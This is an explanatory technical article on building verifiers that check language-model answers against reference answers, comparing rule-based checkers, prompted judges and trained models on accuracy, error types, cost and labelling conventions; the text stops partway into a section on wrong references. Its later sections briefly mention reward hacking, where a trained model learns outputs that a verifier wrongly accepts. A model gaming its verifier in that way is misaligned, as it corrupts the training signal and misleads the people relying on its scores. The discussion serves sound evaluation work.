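# Training a verifier model to check language-model answers against a reference answer

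## What a verifier does and how its errors are counted

A verifier is a model or program that decides whether a language model's answer to a question matches a reference answer, which is an answer already recorded as correct. It takes the question, the reference answer and the response, which is the full text the tested model produced, including any reasoning. It then outputs a single label, "correct" or "incorrect". The verifier does not need to solve the question because it takes the reference answer as given. If the reference answer is wrong, even a flawless verifier will mark right answers as incorrect.

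Checking is not trivial because models seldom reply with a bare answer in a fixed form. A response may run to several pages and include intermediate results and revisions. The final answer, which is the one the model commits to, can also take many forms. *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of "1000" and "10³", "alpha" and "α", and "one hundred" and "100". A verifier has to recognise when two answers are equivalent, meaning that they differ in form but count as the same answer to the question asked.

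Verifiers have two main uses. One is scoring benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions on which researchers compare models. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes how the company, which hosts AI models, used a new verifier to re-evaluate all 3,751 models submitted to its public leaderboard. The other use is reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model produces responses, receives a number called the reward for each, and shifts towards the kinds of response that earned higher rewards. The verifier gives a reward of 1 if it accepts the response and 0 if not. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that, among leading reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 was trained with rewards computed by rules and Seed1.5-Thinking with rewards computed by a model. A verifier's mistakes matter more in training than in scoring, because a wrong verdict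 in training pushes the model towards a wrong answer or away from a right one, while on a benchmark it shifts a score slightly.

There are three kinds of verifier. A rule-based verifier is a program that extracts and compares answers using fixed patterns and symbolic algebra. A prompted judge is a general language model that follows a prompt to check answers, with no training for the task. A trained verifier is a language model that has been fine-tuned, or trained further, on labelled examples of the checking task. xVerify is a family of trained verifiers. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced another, along with VerifierBench, a test set of 2,817 labelled cases.

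### Finding the answer and judging equivalence

Chen and colleagues write the task as a formula:

E(q, r, a_ref) = ψ(ε(q, r), a_ref)

Here q is the question, r is the response and a_ref is the reference answer. The inner function, ε, scores every candidate answer in the response for how well it suits the question and keeps the highest-scoring one as the final answer. The outer function, ψ, compares that final answer with the reference and returns 1 if the two are equivalent and 0 otherwise. The full evaluation, E, applies ε and then ψ.

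The paper further divides ψ by type of content. For mathematics, ψ repairs small syntax errors, puts expressions into a common structure, simplifies the algebra and reconciles physical units, then checks whether the two results are identical. For ordinary language, it measures how similar the two answers are in meaning and accepts them if the similarity reaches a threshold. For symbols, it standardises character codes, fonts and field-specific notation before comparing character by character. An answer that mixes these types must pass on every part.

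A trained verifier handles the whole task at once instead of in stages. xVerify learned to map the question, the whole response and the reference directly to a label, without a separate extractor, algebra routine or similarity threshold. Its developers therefore did not have to write ε and ψ by hand, which is where rule-based verifiers tend to fail. However, its mistakes are harder to trace, because a verdict of "incorrect" does not show whether the model picked out the wrong final answer or found the right one and misjudged it.

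As written, the formula gives ψ the two answers but not the question, and equivalence can depend on the question. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. If the question is which types of teachers are retiring the most, "secondary school" is as good an answer as "secondary school teachers", but the two would not be equivalent if the question were about schools. A trained verifier that also receives the question can learn such distinctions.

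Classifiers for the equivalence half of the task predate current verifiers. The MOCHA dataset of 2020 came with a learned measure of answer quality for reading comprehension, and in 2021 Risch and others trained a similarity model on about 1,000 pairs of answers. Bulian and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT-Base, a small language model, on 9,090 human-rated examples. It agreed with human raters on 89.66% of test pairs, against 54.69% for exact string matching. The researchers had already removed every prediction that matched a reference exactly, so string matching rejected every remaining pair. A word-overlap score with a tuned cut-off is a fairer baseline, and it reached 82.93%. Their classifier compared short answers taken from a passage, so it did not have to find the final answer in a long response.

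### One example, three methods

An example from VerifierBench shows how the methods differ. The task is to find f(g(f(g(f(8))))), where f(x) = √x and g(x) = x². The response evaluates the expression from the inside out, alternating between √8 and 8, and gives √8 as its final answer. The reference answer is 2√2. The two are equal, because √8 = √(4 × 2) = 2√2, so the correct label is "correct".

String comparison sets "√8" beside "2√2", finds different characters and rejects the response.

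A symbolic comparison correctly accepts √8 as equal to 2√2. Math-Verify, a widely used rule-based verifier for mathematics, extracts the answer, converts it into an expression in SymPy, a Python library for exact algebra, and compares the result with the reference, according to the tool's documentation as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms. Drexel University's course page *Sympy* shows that Python's ordinary square-root function turns 8 into the approximation 2.8284271247461903, whereas SymPy keeps the root exact and rewrites it as 2√2, which makes the two sides of the comparison identical. PyTorch's published code for rewarding answers to MATH, the collection of competition problems from which this question comes, compares answers symbolically if Math-Verify is installed and as plain strings if it is not, so √8 would earn the reward only on a machine with that package.

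A language model, whether prompted or trained, reads the question, the reference and the response as text and outputs a label as text. It may write out the simplification first, or it may give the verdict at once, relying on what it learned about roots in training. It is therefore not guaranteed to judge √8 correctly, but it can handle variation that a parser cannot. If the response had ended with "the square root of eight", a symbolic tool would probably have found no expression to convert. In *Rethinking Math Reasoning Evaluation*, Yosef, Anschel and colleagues (2026) object to symbolic comparison on the grounds that it fails to generalise across forms of answer. A language model can also take account of the question's wording. If the question had asked for the simplest form, Liu and colleagues would label √8 incorrect, but a check of algebraic equality alone would still accept it.

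When building VerifierBench, Liu and colleagues discarded every sample on which three Qwen2.5 models of different sizes agreed. For problems from MATH, they also counted Math-Verify's verdict. The √8 sample was kept, so at least one of these four checkers must have disagreed with the others, even though the case looks easy.

### Counting the errors

A verifier can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a wrong answer that it accepts, and a false negative is a correct answer that it rejects. The √8 response is a false negative for string comparison. To count such errors, researchers need a set of responses whose true labels they know, usually from human annotators. Take 100 invented responses, of which 40 are correct:

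| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer is correct | 36 (true positives) | 4 (false negatives) | 40 |
| Final answer is wrong | 6 (false positives) | 54 (true negatives) | 60 |
| Total | 42 | 58 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right: (36 + 54) / 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of accepted responses that deserved it: 36 / 42, or 85.7%. Recall is the share of correct responses that the verifier accepted: 36 / 40, or 90%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays low if either of them is low. It works out as twice the true positives, divided by that same figure plus both kinds of error: 72 / (72 + 6 + 4), or 87.8%. True negatives do not enter into it. (Work on question answering also uses "token F1", a measure of how many words two answers share. It is a different quantity.)

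On a benchmark, the verifier in the table would give the model under test a score of 42%, when the model actually got 40% of the questions right. The ten wrong verdicts change the score by only two points because wrongly accepted answers raise it and wrongly rejected answers lower it. In training, these errors do not cancel, because each response receives its own reward.

These figures depend on the responses as well as on the verifier. Suppose the same verifier, which still misjudges one in ten correct answers and one in ten wrong ones, checks a weaker model that gets only 10 of 100 questions right. It accepts 9 correct answers and 9 wrong ones. Accuracy is still 90%, but precision drops to 50% and F1 to 64.3%, and the weaker model's reported score is 18%, nearly double the true one. A program that rejected every answer would also reach 90% accuracy here, with a recall of zero.

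F1 is lower than accuracy exactly when true negatives outnumber true positives. On the mathematics questions in a set that Chen and colleagues held back to test generalisation, their smallest model has an accuracy of 91.94% and an F1 score of 80.00%, which means that about 76% of its verdicts were correct rejections and about 16% were correct acceptances. On short-answer questions from the same set, its accuracy and F1 are both about 97%. Yan and colleagues balanced their main benchmark, with one correct and one wrong response to each question, but 709 of the 1,000 responses in their harder set are wrong. A verifier that rejected every response in the harder set would have an accuracy of 70.9%, which is the baseline for judging other accuracies on that set.

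Different kinds of verifier also tend to make different errors. String comparison mostly errs by rejecting correct answers, as it did with √8, while language models seem to err more by accepting wrong ones. Liu and colleagues sent the samples that their models disagreed on to human annotators, and most were wrong answers, which they take as a sign that such judges tend towards false positives. Yan and colleagues also found that larger models were more likely to accept wrong answers. Both observations come from samples chosen because models disagreed about them, so they are better evidence about hard cases than about everyday ones. Some datasets add a third label for invalid responses, such as truncated ones. Liu and colleagues count these as incorrect when they compute the two-way measures.

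### Verifiers and judges of other kinds

In an older and still common sense, a "verifier" is a model that never sees a reference answer. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained one at OpenAI on grade-school mathematics. They fine-tuned a model to write solutions, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled each by whether it reached the right final answer. They then trained a second model to estimate the probability that a solution was correct, given only the problem and the solution. At test time, the first model wrote 100 solutions to a new problem, and the system returned the one the second model ranked highest. *V-STaR* (2024), a later paper on the same idea, uses the usual names, calling the ranking model an outcome-supervised reward model and the procedure best-of-k.

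That training used reference answers to produce the labels, but the model had none when judging answers. Yan and colleagues write a reference-free reward as R(q, r), a function of the question and response, and a reference-based reward as R(q, gt, r), where gt is the reference answer. With the reference answer, the model only has to judge whether two answers agree, instead of whether an answer is true, which may be as hard as solving the question.

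Cobbe and colleagues also use "false positive" to mean a solution that reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning. A reference-based verifier is right to accept such a solution because only the final answer counts. This is a limitation, since a lucky guess gets the same mark as a sound derivation. Process verifiers look for flawed reasoning by checking a solution step by step. Liu and colleagues report that evaluators seldom use them because they are unstable and expensive, and that they have not clearly outperformed outcome checks in reinforcement learning.

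Judges of quality or preference differ more from verifiers. Models such as JudgeLM and Prometheus 2 rate a response for qualities like helpfulness and relevance, or pick the better of two, often where no single right answer exists. Researchers test preference models by how often they give the better response of a pair the higher score, and a model can do well on that measure without being able to tell whether either response is correct. A cut-off can turn a rating into a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect", but Chen and colleagues consider this unreliable because developers did not train these judges to make that decision.

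## Deciding whether to train a verifier

A team that needs a verifier can write rules, prompt a general model, train a model, or combine these. The choice depends on each option's accuracy on the answers the team expects, its cost, speed and upkeep, and how easily someone can trace a wrong verdict. In early 2025 the published results favoured training. By 2026 small general models with only a prompt did about as well as many trained verifiers, so the case for training now depends mainly on how small and fast the verifier has to be.

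### What rules can check

Chen and colleagues ran six rule-based evaluation frameworks on the VAR test set, which holds 6,122 responses to multiple-choice, mathematics, short-answer and classification questions. Math-Verify did best on mathematics, with an accuracy of 86.70%, but reached only 65.91% overall. Because it is a mathematics tool, it accepted none of the correct answers to classification questions, and its 29.66% accuracy there came entirely from rejecting wrong ones.

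OpenCompass, a general evaluation framework, and DeepSeek's mathematics checker are about equally accurate, although their published overall accuracies are 27 points apart. OpenCompass has the highest of the six, 79.64%, and DeepSeek's checker has 52.52%. The gap arises because the comparison counts unsupported items as errors for DeepSeek's checker but excludes them for OpenCompass, which does not support short-answer or classification questions and was scored on only the other 3,994 items. Counting the unsupported items as errors would lower OpenCompass's accuracy to about 52%, and excluding them would raise that of DeepSeek's checker to about 80.5%.

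Long responses cause many of a rule-based verifier's errors. The verifier usually finds the final answer with a regular expression, a search pattern such as "the answer is" followed by a value. If the answer changes partway through the response, a pattern that takes the first match returns the old answer. A pattern that takes the last number in the text may return a number from a closing remark. Even when the pattern finds the right passage, the parser may fail to read it if the LaTeX (the markup that models use for formulas) is missing a bracket.

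Rule-based verifiers are nearly always right when they accept an answer, but they also reject many correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three of them on a strong reasoning model's answers to questions from four mathematics training sets. Precision was above 99% for all three, but average recall was only 86%, and it fell to 78% on Skywork-OR1, one of the harder sets. Recall also fell as the models under test got stronger, because stronger models solved harder questions whose answers the rules often misjudge. On a set of general science questions, Math-Verify accepted only 47% of the correct answers.

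Some teams choose questions that rule-based checkers can handle. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, did this and trained no verifier. They kept only mathematics problems with numerical answers for training, so that Math-Verify could check them reliably. They used exact string matching for a question-answering set, and prompted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to judge several test sets with freer answers. Restricting the training problems this way takes little compute, but it leaves out those whose answers are sets, intervals or sentences.

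### Prompted judges and the early case for training

On the VAR test set, GPT-4o was 96.39% accurate when it gave its verdict directly and 96.95% accurate when it reasoned step by step first. Checking the whole set cost $13.09 without reasoning and $20.15 with it. CompassJudger-1-32B, an open model trained as a general-purpose judge, scored 91.69% overall but only 84.30% on mathematics, and its 14-billion-parameter version scored 51.37% overall. All three models date from 2024.

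Chen and colleagues' trained verifiers looked strong against them. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, reached 96.85%, and the best, with seven billion, reached 97.50%. But GPT-4o and the trained verifiers both had an advantage on this test set. GPT-4o had supplied the first labels, which human annotators then rechecked, and the trained verifiers had learned from responses drawn from the same sources. On the held-back generalisation set, GPT-4o scored 96.18% without reasoning and 95.92% with it, while the trained verifiers ranged from 95.53% to 96.65%. Training had produced a verifier about as accurate as GPT-4o and small enough to run on a single graphics processor (GPU).

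### Newer general models

Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026), in *AutoVerifier*, compared published verifiers with GPT-5.4-Mini, a small general model from OpenAI, on four test sets totalling 8,295 cases. They first gave GPT-5.4-Mini the prompts that the test sets' developers published, then their own prompt, and finally added code modules that decide some cases before they reach the model. They also repeated the last two steps with Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters.

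| Verifier | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard | SCI-VerifyBench | VerifierBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 66.95 | 76.00 | 60.32 | 59.92 | 65.80 |
| xVerify-8B (trained) | 91.95 | 83.10 | 80.16 | 80.80 | 84.00 |
| CompassVerifier-32B (trained) | 92.55 | 87.90 | 86.24 | 90.80 | 89.37 |
| SCI-Verifier-8B (trained) | – | 90.30 | 86.28 | 93.01 | 89.86 (three sets) |
| CoSineVerifier-Tool-4B (trained, uses tools) | 96.60 | 91.90 | 89.70 | – | 92.73 (three sets) |
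| Qwen3-4B, new prompt | 95.40 | 90.39 | 83.64 | 87.82 | 89.31 |
| Qwen3-4B, new prompt and code | 96.40 | 92.43 | 86.44 | 91.20 | 91.62 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, official prompts | 96.30 | 90.29 | 86.76 | 90.77 | 91.03 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, new prompt | 96.20 | 90.49 | 86.80 | 91.66 | 91.29 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, new prompt and code | 96.75 | 92.43 | 89.92 | 93.11 | 93.05 |

With the official prompts, GPT-5.4-Mini averaged 91.03%, against 89.37% for CompassVerifier-32B. The two score about the same on CompassVerifier's own test set, VerifierBench, and nearly all of the gap comes from the two VerifyBench sets. The 8-billion-parameter xVerify model drops more outside its own test set. It scored 97.29% on that set, the VAR test set, but averages 84.00% across the sets compared here, although differences in labelling rules may explain part of the drop. Qwen3-4B, which was not trained for the task, averages within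 a tenth of a point of CompassVerifier-32B at an eighth of its size.

The averages for SCI-Verifier and CoSineVerifier each leave out one test set, so they are not directly comparable with the others. On the three sets with reported results for CoSineVerifier-Tool-4B, it averages 92.73%, compared with 91.12% for GPT-5.4-Mini with official prompts and 89.81% for Qwen3-4B. A trained verifier that can run calculations is therefore about three points ahead of a model of the same size that was not trained as a verifier, and the evidence against training applies mainly to verifiers from early and mid-2025.

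Differences of a point or so at this level mean little. Zhao and colleagues inspected 80 cases, 20 from each test set, in which their final verifier disagreed with the label. They attributed 53 to faulty labels or ambiguous questions and the other 27 to the verifier.

### How AutoVerifier builds its code modules

AutoVerifier improves a verifier without changing the model's weights. It is based on the idea that many errors recur because the verifier lacks a convention that the human labellers followed. For example, if the reference answer is 1 + π, an answer of 1 + 3.14 is wrong in an exact calculation but may be acceptable in an applied problem that calls for a rounded value.

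Construction starts with 5,000 labelled examples, some from VAR. The current verifier, which at first is only GPT-5.4-Mini with a basic prompt, judges every example, and the system collects the cases where the verdict differs from the label. It groups these cases by type of answer and type of error, then drops any group that is based on a single example or on the quirks of one test set.

For each remaining group, the larger GPT-5.5 writes a rule card that specifies when the rule applies, how to compare the answers, and when to abstain (return no verdict). The card also lists examples that the rule should decide and similar-looking counterexamples that it must not get wrong. One card covers missing units, as when a question requires a torque in newton metres, the reference is 6.79 Nm and the response gives 6.79. The rule accepts the bare number because the question fixes the unit, but it abstains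 if the response ends with several numbers or uses an unsupported unit.

If ordinary code can carry out the comparison, GPT-5.5 writes a code module for it. If the comparison needs judgement, the lesson goes into the model's prompt instead. Before a module enters the verifier, it must pass replay validation, which has four parts:

- On the supporting examples, the module must apply and return the right label.
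- On the counterexamples, it must abstain or return the right label.
- It must decide cases that existing modules do not already cover.
- On a rerun of the full construction set, it must add no wrong verdicts.

The system stores rejected modules so that it does not propose them again. After ten rounds, Zhao and colleagues froze the modules, their order and the prompt, and only then ran the test sets. In use, the modules run in that order, and the first to return "correct" or "incorrect" determines the verdict. The response goes to the model only if every module abstains.

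One revision, to a routine that ignored capitalization, shows why the checks matter. Ignoring case is harmless for most words but wrong for genotypes, where case carries meaning. In a question about corn genetics, the reference was AaCCRr and the response gave AaCCrr, which differs only in the case of one letter. The revised module keeps the case and rejects the answer if the two identifiers differ, but it abstains if the reference string appears anywhere in the response.

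On the four test sets, the modules decided 2,665 cases, which cut calls to the model by 32.13%. Their verdicts matched the label every time, including in 149 cases that GPT-5.4-Mini had got wrong with the same prompt. Those 149 cases account for the whole gain from the code. A perfect record is surprising because the test sets contain faulty labels, but the modules decide only clear-cut cases, and an overlap check found no test case copied into the construction set.

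Careless rules can introduce errors. Zhao and colleagues also put a few generic rules, such as exact matching and comparison of option letters, in front of the same model. These rules settled 502 cases but overturned 15 of the model's correct verdicts, and total accuracy fell from 91.15% to 91.02%. In another test, the researchers loosened the checks on 200 candidate modules. With the full set of checks, 20 modules passed and made no recorded errors. When modules only had to pass their supporting examples, 95 were accepted, and they made 36 errors on the full rerun and 286 on counterexamples.

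These modules are also easier to inspect and repair than a trained verifier. Each module verdict includes the identifier of the rule that produced it, so a maintainer can find the faulty line, change it and rerun the examples. To correct a recurring mistake in a trained verifier, its developers have to collect new labelled examples, train again and retest everything. A prompt is quick to edit, but an edit can change verdicts on unrelated questions. A hosted model can also change without its users' knowledge. Luo and colleagues avoided this by running their judge on their own machines with fixed software, which made its verdicts almost fully repeatable.

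### Rules first, then a small trained model

Because rules rarely accept a wrong answer but often reject a right one, a second verifier need only recheck the answers they reject. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, trained a model to do this. They first measured how often rules reject right answers, using Big-Math-RL-Verified, a collection of more than 250,000 math problems. A seven-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote four responses to each problem, and Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based tool, checked them. Among the responses that put their final answer in the required format, the tool rejected about 226,000. Two language models then rechecked these, and the researchers counted a rejection as a false negative only if both models judged the answer correct. Both did so for about 87,000 of the rejections, or 38.5%. The researchers checked 200 of these cases by hand and agreed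 with 199.

The most common cause was ordinary language in either answer, followed by formatting and then differences in notation, such as an interval in one answer and an inequality in the other. In one example, the reference answer is that a stopped clock shows the correct time more often, and the response is only "stopped".

The 38.5% is a share of rejections, not of all responses, and it varies with the questions and the tool. In Huang and colleagues' data, random guessing had a precision of 17% on answers that Math-Verify had not accepted, which implies that about one in six of them was correct.

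Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 159,000 examples, half labelled "True" and half "False". The model reads the question, the reference answer and the extracted final answer, then outputs "True" or "False". In use, Prime Verifier checks each response first. If it accepts the response, the reward is 1; otherwise, the trained model decides. This arrangement lengthened a reinforcement-learning run by only 6%. The researchers also trained a version that writes an analysis before its verdict, but dropped it because it gave similar results and training took 53.73 hours instead of 18.71.

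A cascade of this kind can only turn rejections into acceptances. It still accepts the few wrong answers that the rules accept, plus any that the model wrongly accepts. It also can't help when the rules fail to find the final answer, because TinyV receives only what the rules have extracted. A verifier that takes the whole response as input, such as xVerify, can recover from that failure but has more text to process.

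Training has helped small models most in the second stage. Huang and colleagues gave several models only the answers that Math-Verify had not accepted. Qwen2.5-7B, which was not trained for the task, had an average precision of 84% but recovered only 51% of the correct answers. A trained verifier with 1.5 billion parameters, general-verifier, had a precision of 90% and recovered 86%. On Skywork-OR1, where rules found about 78% of the correct answers, general-verifier recovered 84% of the rest, bringing total recall to about 96%. Qwen2.5-7B recovered 34%, for a total of about 85%. However, Huang and colleagues found that some verifiers that scored better on such tests were easier to fool in reinforcement learning.

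### The cost of a million checks

The running cost depends on response length and prices. The following figures are based on the assumptions that a check takes 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of input and 20 of output, that a small hosted model costs $0.75 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, and that a GPU costs $3 an hour. Chen and colleagues timed their verifiers on samples of 200 responses, which works out to about 55 GPU-hours per million checks for the half-billion-parameter model and 92 for the seven-billion-parameter one. For the cascade, the assumptions are that rules accept 40% of responses and that a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, at the speed Chen and colleagues measured, rechecks the rest.

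| Method | Cost of one million checks |
|---|---|
| Rules alone | close to zero |
| Rules, then a trained 1.5B model | about $110 |
| Trained 0.5B model | about $165 |
| Trained 7B model | about $280 |
| Small hosted model with AutoVerifier's modules | about $570 |
| Small hosted model | about $840 |
| GPT-4o, at the cost Chen and colleagues paid | about $2,140 |
| GPT-4o with reasoning, at the cost they paid | about $3,290 |

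These figures depend most on how much the model reasons before each verdict. If the small hosted model wrote 500 tokens of reasoning each time, its cost would rise from $840 to about $3,000.

The table leaves out the cost of building each verifier. Eight annotators worked on VAR for 15 days, which would cost $24,000 at an assumed $200 a day each. A trained 7B model saves about $560 per million checks compared with the small hosted model, so it would take about 43 million checks to recover that cost. One of Xu and colleagues' training runs used 5,000 questions, eight responses to each and 12 passes through the data, or 480,000 checks, so it would take about 90 such runs. If language models supplied nearly all the labels, as they did for TinyV, and the total cost were $3,000, about 11 runs would be enough.

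Building AutoVerifier's modules also costs money, which Zhao and colleagues put at about $5,100 in tokens at GPT-5.5 prices. The modules save about $270 per million checks under these assumptions, so it would take about 19 million checks to recover that cost. The gain in accuracy is a stronger reason to build them.

A team with its own GPUs can run an untrained open model for less than the hosted model costs. The untrained model needs no labelled training data, and it costs about as much to run as a trained model of the same size if both give their verdicts without reasoning. Training therefore doesn't reduce running costs, so only a gain in accuracy can justify it. CoSineVerifier-Tool-4B's three-point lead over Qwen3-4B would mean about 29,000 fewer wrong verdicts per million, though its use of tools adds to the running cost.

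Training a verifier is rarely worthwhile for benchmark scoring. Testing twenty models on a 10,000-question benchmark requires 200,000 checks, which would cost about $170 with the small hosted model. Training makes more sense for repeated reinforcement-learning runs in which the verifier must answer quickly and many answers take forms that rules misjudge. Even then, a trained verifier is worth building only if rule-based checks followed by an open model not trained as a verifier make too many mistakes, so the team should first label a few hundred of its own responses and test that combination on them.

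## Writing the rules for what counts as a match

Before a team collects training data for a verifier, it has to decide what the labels "correct" and "incorrect" mean. If annotators accept 0.33 as a match for 1/3, the verifier will learn to accept it. If some accept it and others reject it, the verifier has no consistent rule to learn. The rules need to consider the question as well as whether the two values are equal, because 0.33 is right if the question asks for two decimal places and wrong if it asks for an exact fraction.

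Rule-based verifiers also have conventions, which their developers set in code. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes an audit of four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers. Depending on the configuration, the checkers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of a set of reference answers rewritten in mathematically equivalent forms.

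### The VAR annotation guide

Chen and colleagues wrote a guide for the people who labelled VAR, the dataset used to train xVerify. The guide sets a separate standard for each of four question types.

For multiple-choice questions, annotators accept the option's label, its text or both. If the two disagree, they go by the text. In one VAR question about which kind of map shows the global distribution of coal, the reference answer is option III, a thematic map. Under the guide, "(II) thematic map" would be correct and "(III) location map" would be incorrect.

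The standard for a short answer depends on its type. A sentence must have the same meaning as the reference, a number must be mathematically equal to it (so "12,000" matches "12000"), and a name, place or date must match it character for character. Taken literally, the last rule excludes "March 5, 1990" when the reference is "5 March 1990". Annotators can apply this rule consistently, but it produces the same false negatives as string comparison, and a language model could otherwise avoid them.

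Classification questions have a fixed set of labels, and the response must give the correct label exactly. For mathematics questions, any expression equivalent to the reference answer is correct. If annotators cannot read a formula in its LaTeX source, they compile it first.

The guide also covers several special cases:

- If a response gives one answer and then calculates another, the later answer counts. If it keeps changing and never settles, it is incorrect.
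- If a response breaks off during a final check but has already given a clear answer, annotators judge that answer. If it breaks off before giving one, it is incorrect.
- If a response has nothing to do with the question but happens to contain the right answer, it is incorrect.

The prompt that xVerify receives with each case leaves out some of these rules. It accepts either the correct option label or the correct option text, but doesn't cover responses in which the two disagree. For questions without options, the answer must match the reference in content and meaning, but the strings need not be identical. xVerify therefore has to infer the missing rules from its training labels, many of which came from GPT-4o, whose two prompts leave out the same rules. GPT-4o could label "(III) location map" either correct or incorrect, and a person would not necessarily have rechecked that label in the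 training set. A team can avoid this problem by giving the same rules to its annotators, its annotator model and the verifier.

### CompassVerifier's error patterns

Liu and colleagues derived their rules from mistakes. They asked annotators to give a reason with every label, then grouped the reasons into more than 30 patterns, each with the label it calls for. (They later used the patterns to generate extra training examples.)

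Many of the patterns depend on what the question asks for. An equivalent formula is normally correct, but an unsimplified one, such as √8, is wrong if the question asks for the simplest form. Without this exception, a model asked to simplify 6/8 could pass by repeating 6/8. An answer also fails if it ignores an output format specified in the question. If a puzzle asks for an expression that uses each number once and has a given sum, an answer that repeats a number fails even if its sum is correct.

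How to read a reference that lists several answers also depends on the wording of the question. If the reference is "2 or −2" and the question asks for a number whose square is 4, either value is enough. If the question asks for all such numbers, a response with only one of them is incorrect.

Some small differences are always errors. The intervals [0, 1) and [0, 1] differ by one point, but a response with the wrong endpoint is incorrect. In one VerifierBench case, the task is to sort 17 words alphabetically. The response puts "octennial" before "ocean" but gets everything else right, and it is labeled "incorrect".

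Other patterns cover correct answers that look wrong. A response may use different units from the reference answer if the values agree after conversion. If a question asks how much a quantity fell, 20 and −20 can both be correct, because some writers mark a decrease with a minus sign. A response to a multiple-choice question may express a lot of doubt, as long as it ends with the right option.

Two patterns in the catalogue can conflict. One accepts a response that answers every part of a question correctly in its reasoning, even if it never gathers the answers at the end. The other rejects a response if the number of final answers differs from the number in the reference. A response that solves three parts in turn but restates only the last fits both patterns, so a team that adopts the catalogue has to choose between them.

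### Numerical tolerance

Rules for rounding conflict more openly. Zhao and colleagues give the example of comparing 1 + 3.14 with 1 + π, which is 4.14 versus about 4.1416, a difference of 0.04%. The VAR guide requires mathematical equivalence, so the rounded answer fails. It would pass under one of the four answer-checking prompts that Liu and colleagues published, which allows a 1% tolerance for floating-point variations.

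That tolerance also conflicts with their own catalogue, under which a response with more decimal places than the reference is incorrect if it rounds to a different value. For example, if the reference is 3.14 and the response is 3.146, the response rounds to 3.15 and is incorrect under the catalogue. Under the 1% prompt it is correct, because it is within 0.2% of the reference. Two of the other prompts accept values that match "when rounded appropriately", so this response would be incorrect under those too.

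A percentage tolerance that applies to every number can let wrong answers pass. One VAR question asks for the year in which a scientist won an award. The reference is 2009 and the response gives 2001, which is 0.4% away. A 1% tolerance would allow every year from 1989 to 2029. The prompt's mention of floating-point variations implies that years are exempt, but it would be safer to exclude years, counts and other exact integers by name. Rule-based verifiers have similar faults. Gupta and Joshi report that one accepts answers that are off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or larger.

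A rule that accepts rounded answers is incomplete unless it specifies how to round a final 5. If the reference is 0.125, a response of 0.12 matches under rounding to the nearest even digit but not under rounding up, which gives 0.13. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on long data-analysis tasks, is stricter. Its grader rejects 0.12 for 0.125, ignores trailing zeros, and allows a tolerance only where the reference specifies one.

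Storing the tolerance with the reference is the easiest of these conventions to label consistently, and it leaves the decision to the person who wrote the question and knows what precision it needs. But most existing datasets have no field for the tolerance, and until someone adds one, the strict rule produces false negatives when answers are reasonably rounded. Liu and colleagues left numerical answers that had no clear threshold out of VerifierBench, so a high score there does not show that a verifier handles rounding well.

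### Two labels or three

VAR has two labels. VerifierBench adds a third, "invalid", for 199 of its 2,817 cases, or about 7%. In one of these, the response to an engineering question about a falling droplet of molten lead sets up the formula, starts on the droplet's volume and stops in the middle of a word. An annotator following the VAR guide would label this response "incorrect" because it never reaches an answer.

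The choice between two labels and three can change a benchmark score. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, with 60 correct responses, 30 wrong ones and 10 that break off. With two labels, it scores 60%. If a third label marks the unfinished responses as invalid, the evaluator can still count them as failures and report 60%, or leave them out and report 60 of 90, which is 66.7%. Leaving them out favours a model that runs out of space on hard questions, because those questions no longer count. But if the ten responses were invalid because the questions were faulty, leaving them out would be fair, as long as the evaluator did so for every model.

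VerifierBench uses "invalid" both for responses that break off, loop, refuse or become garbled and for items whose question or reference answer is faulty. Two of Liu and colleagues' prompts have the judge specify whether an invalid response is incomplete, repetitive or a refusal. With a further category for faulty items, an evaluator could remove those items and still count the invalid responses as failures.

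In reinforcement learning, a two-label verifier gives a truncated response a reward of 0, the same as a wrong answer. This discourages the reasoning up to that point, even though it may have been sound. Gupta and Joshi describe this penalty as a source of noise in the reward. The alternative is masking, or leaving truncated responses out of the training update. According to the studies they cite, masking helps when the limit on response length is short but not when it is long. A plausible reason is that a short limit cuts off many good solutions, while a response that reaches a long limit is more likely to be repeating itself or making no progress.

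A third label makes masking possible by marking which responses to leave out. Liu and colleagues did not use it for masking, and their reinforcement-learning runs used the usual reward of 1 or 0. They argue for the label because invalid responses are especially prone to reward hacking, in which a model learns to produce outputs that the verifier wrongly accepts. With a reward of 1 or 0, the label can help only indirectly, if learning to recognise loops and truncation makes the verifier less likely to accept responses that contain them.

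Labeling responses as correct, incorrect or invalid is harder than labeling them as only correct or incorrect. When Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o on VerifierBench, its accuracy was 76.4% with invalid cases counted as incorrect, but 67.7% when it had to label them separately. CompassVerifier-32B, which had learned the distinction in training, fell only from 90.8% to 89.4%.

### Wrong reference answers

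All four of Liu and colleagues' prompts state that the reference answer is correct and the question valid, and that the judge must never question either. This instruction guards against a common failure, in which the judge doesn't follow the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) measured this failure in *Judging Against the Reference* by replacing reference answers with wrong ones and pairing each replacement with two responses, one that agreed with it and one that gave the original answer. A judge that follows the reference should accept the first response and reject the second.

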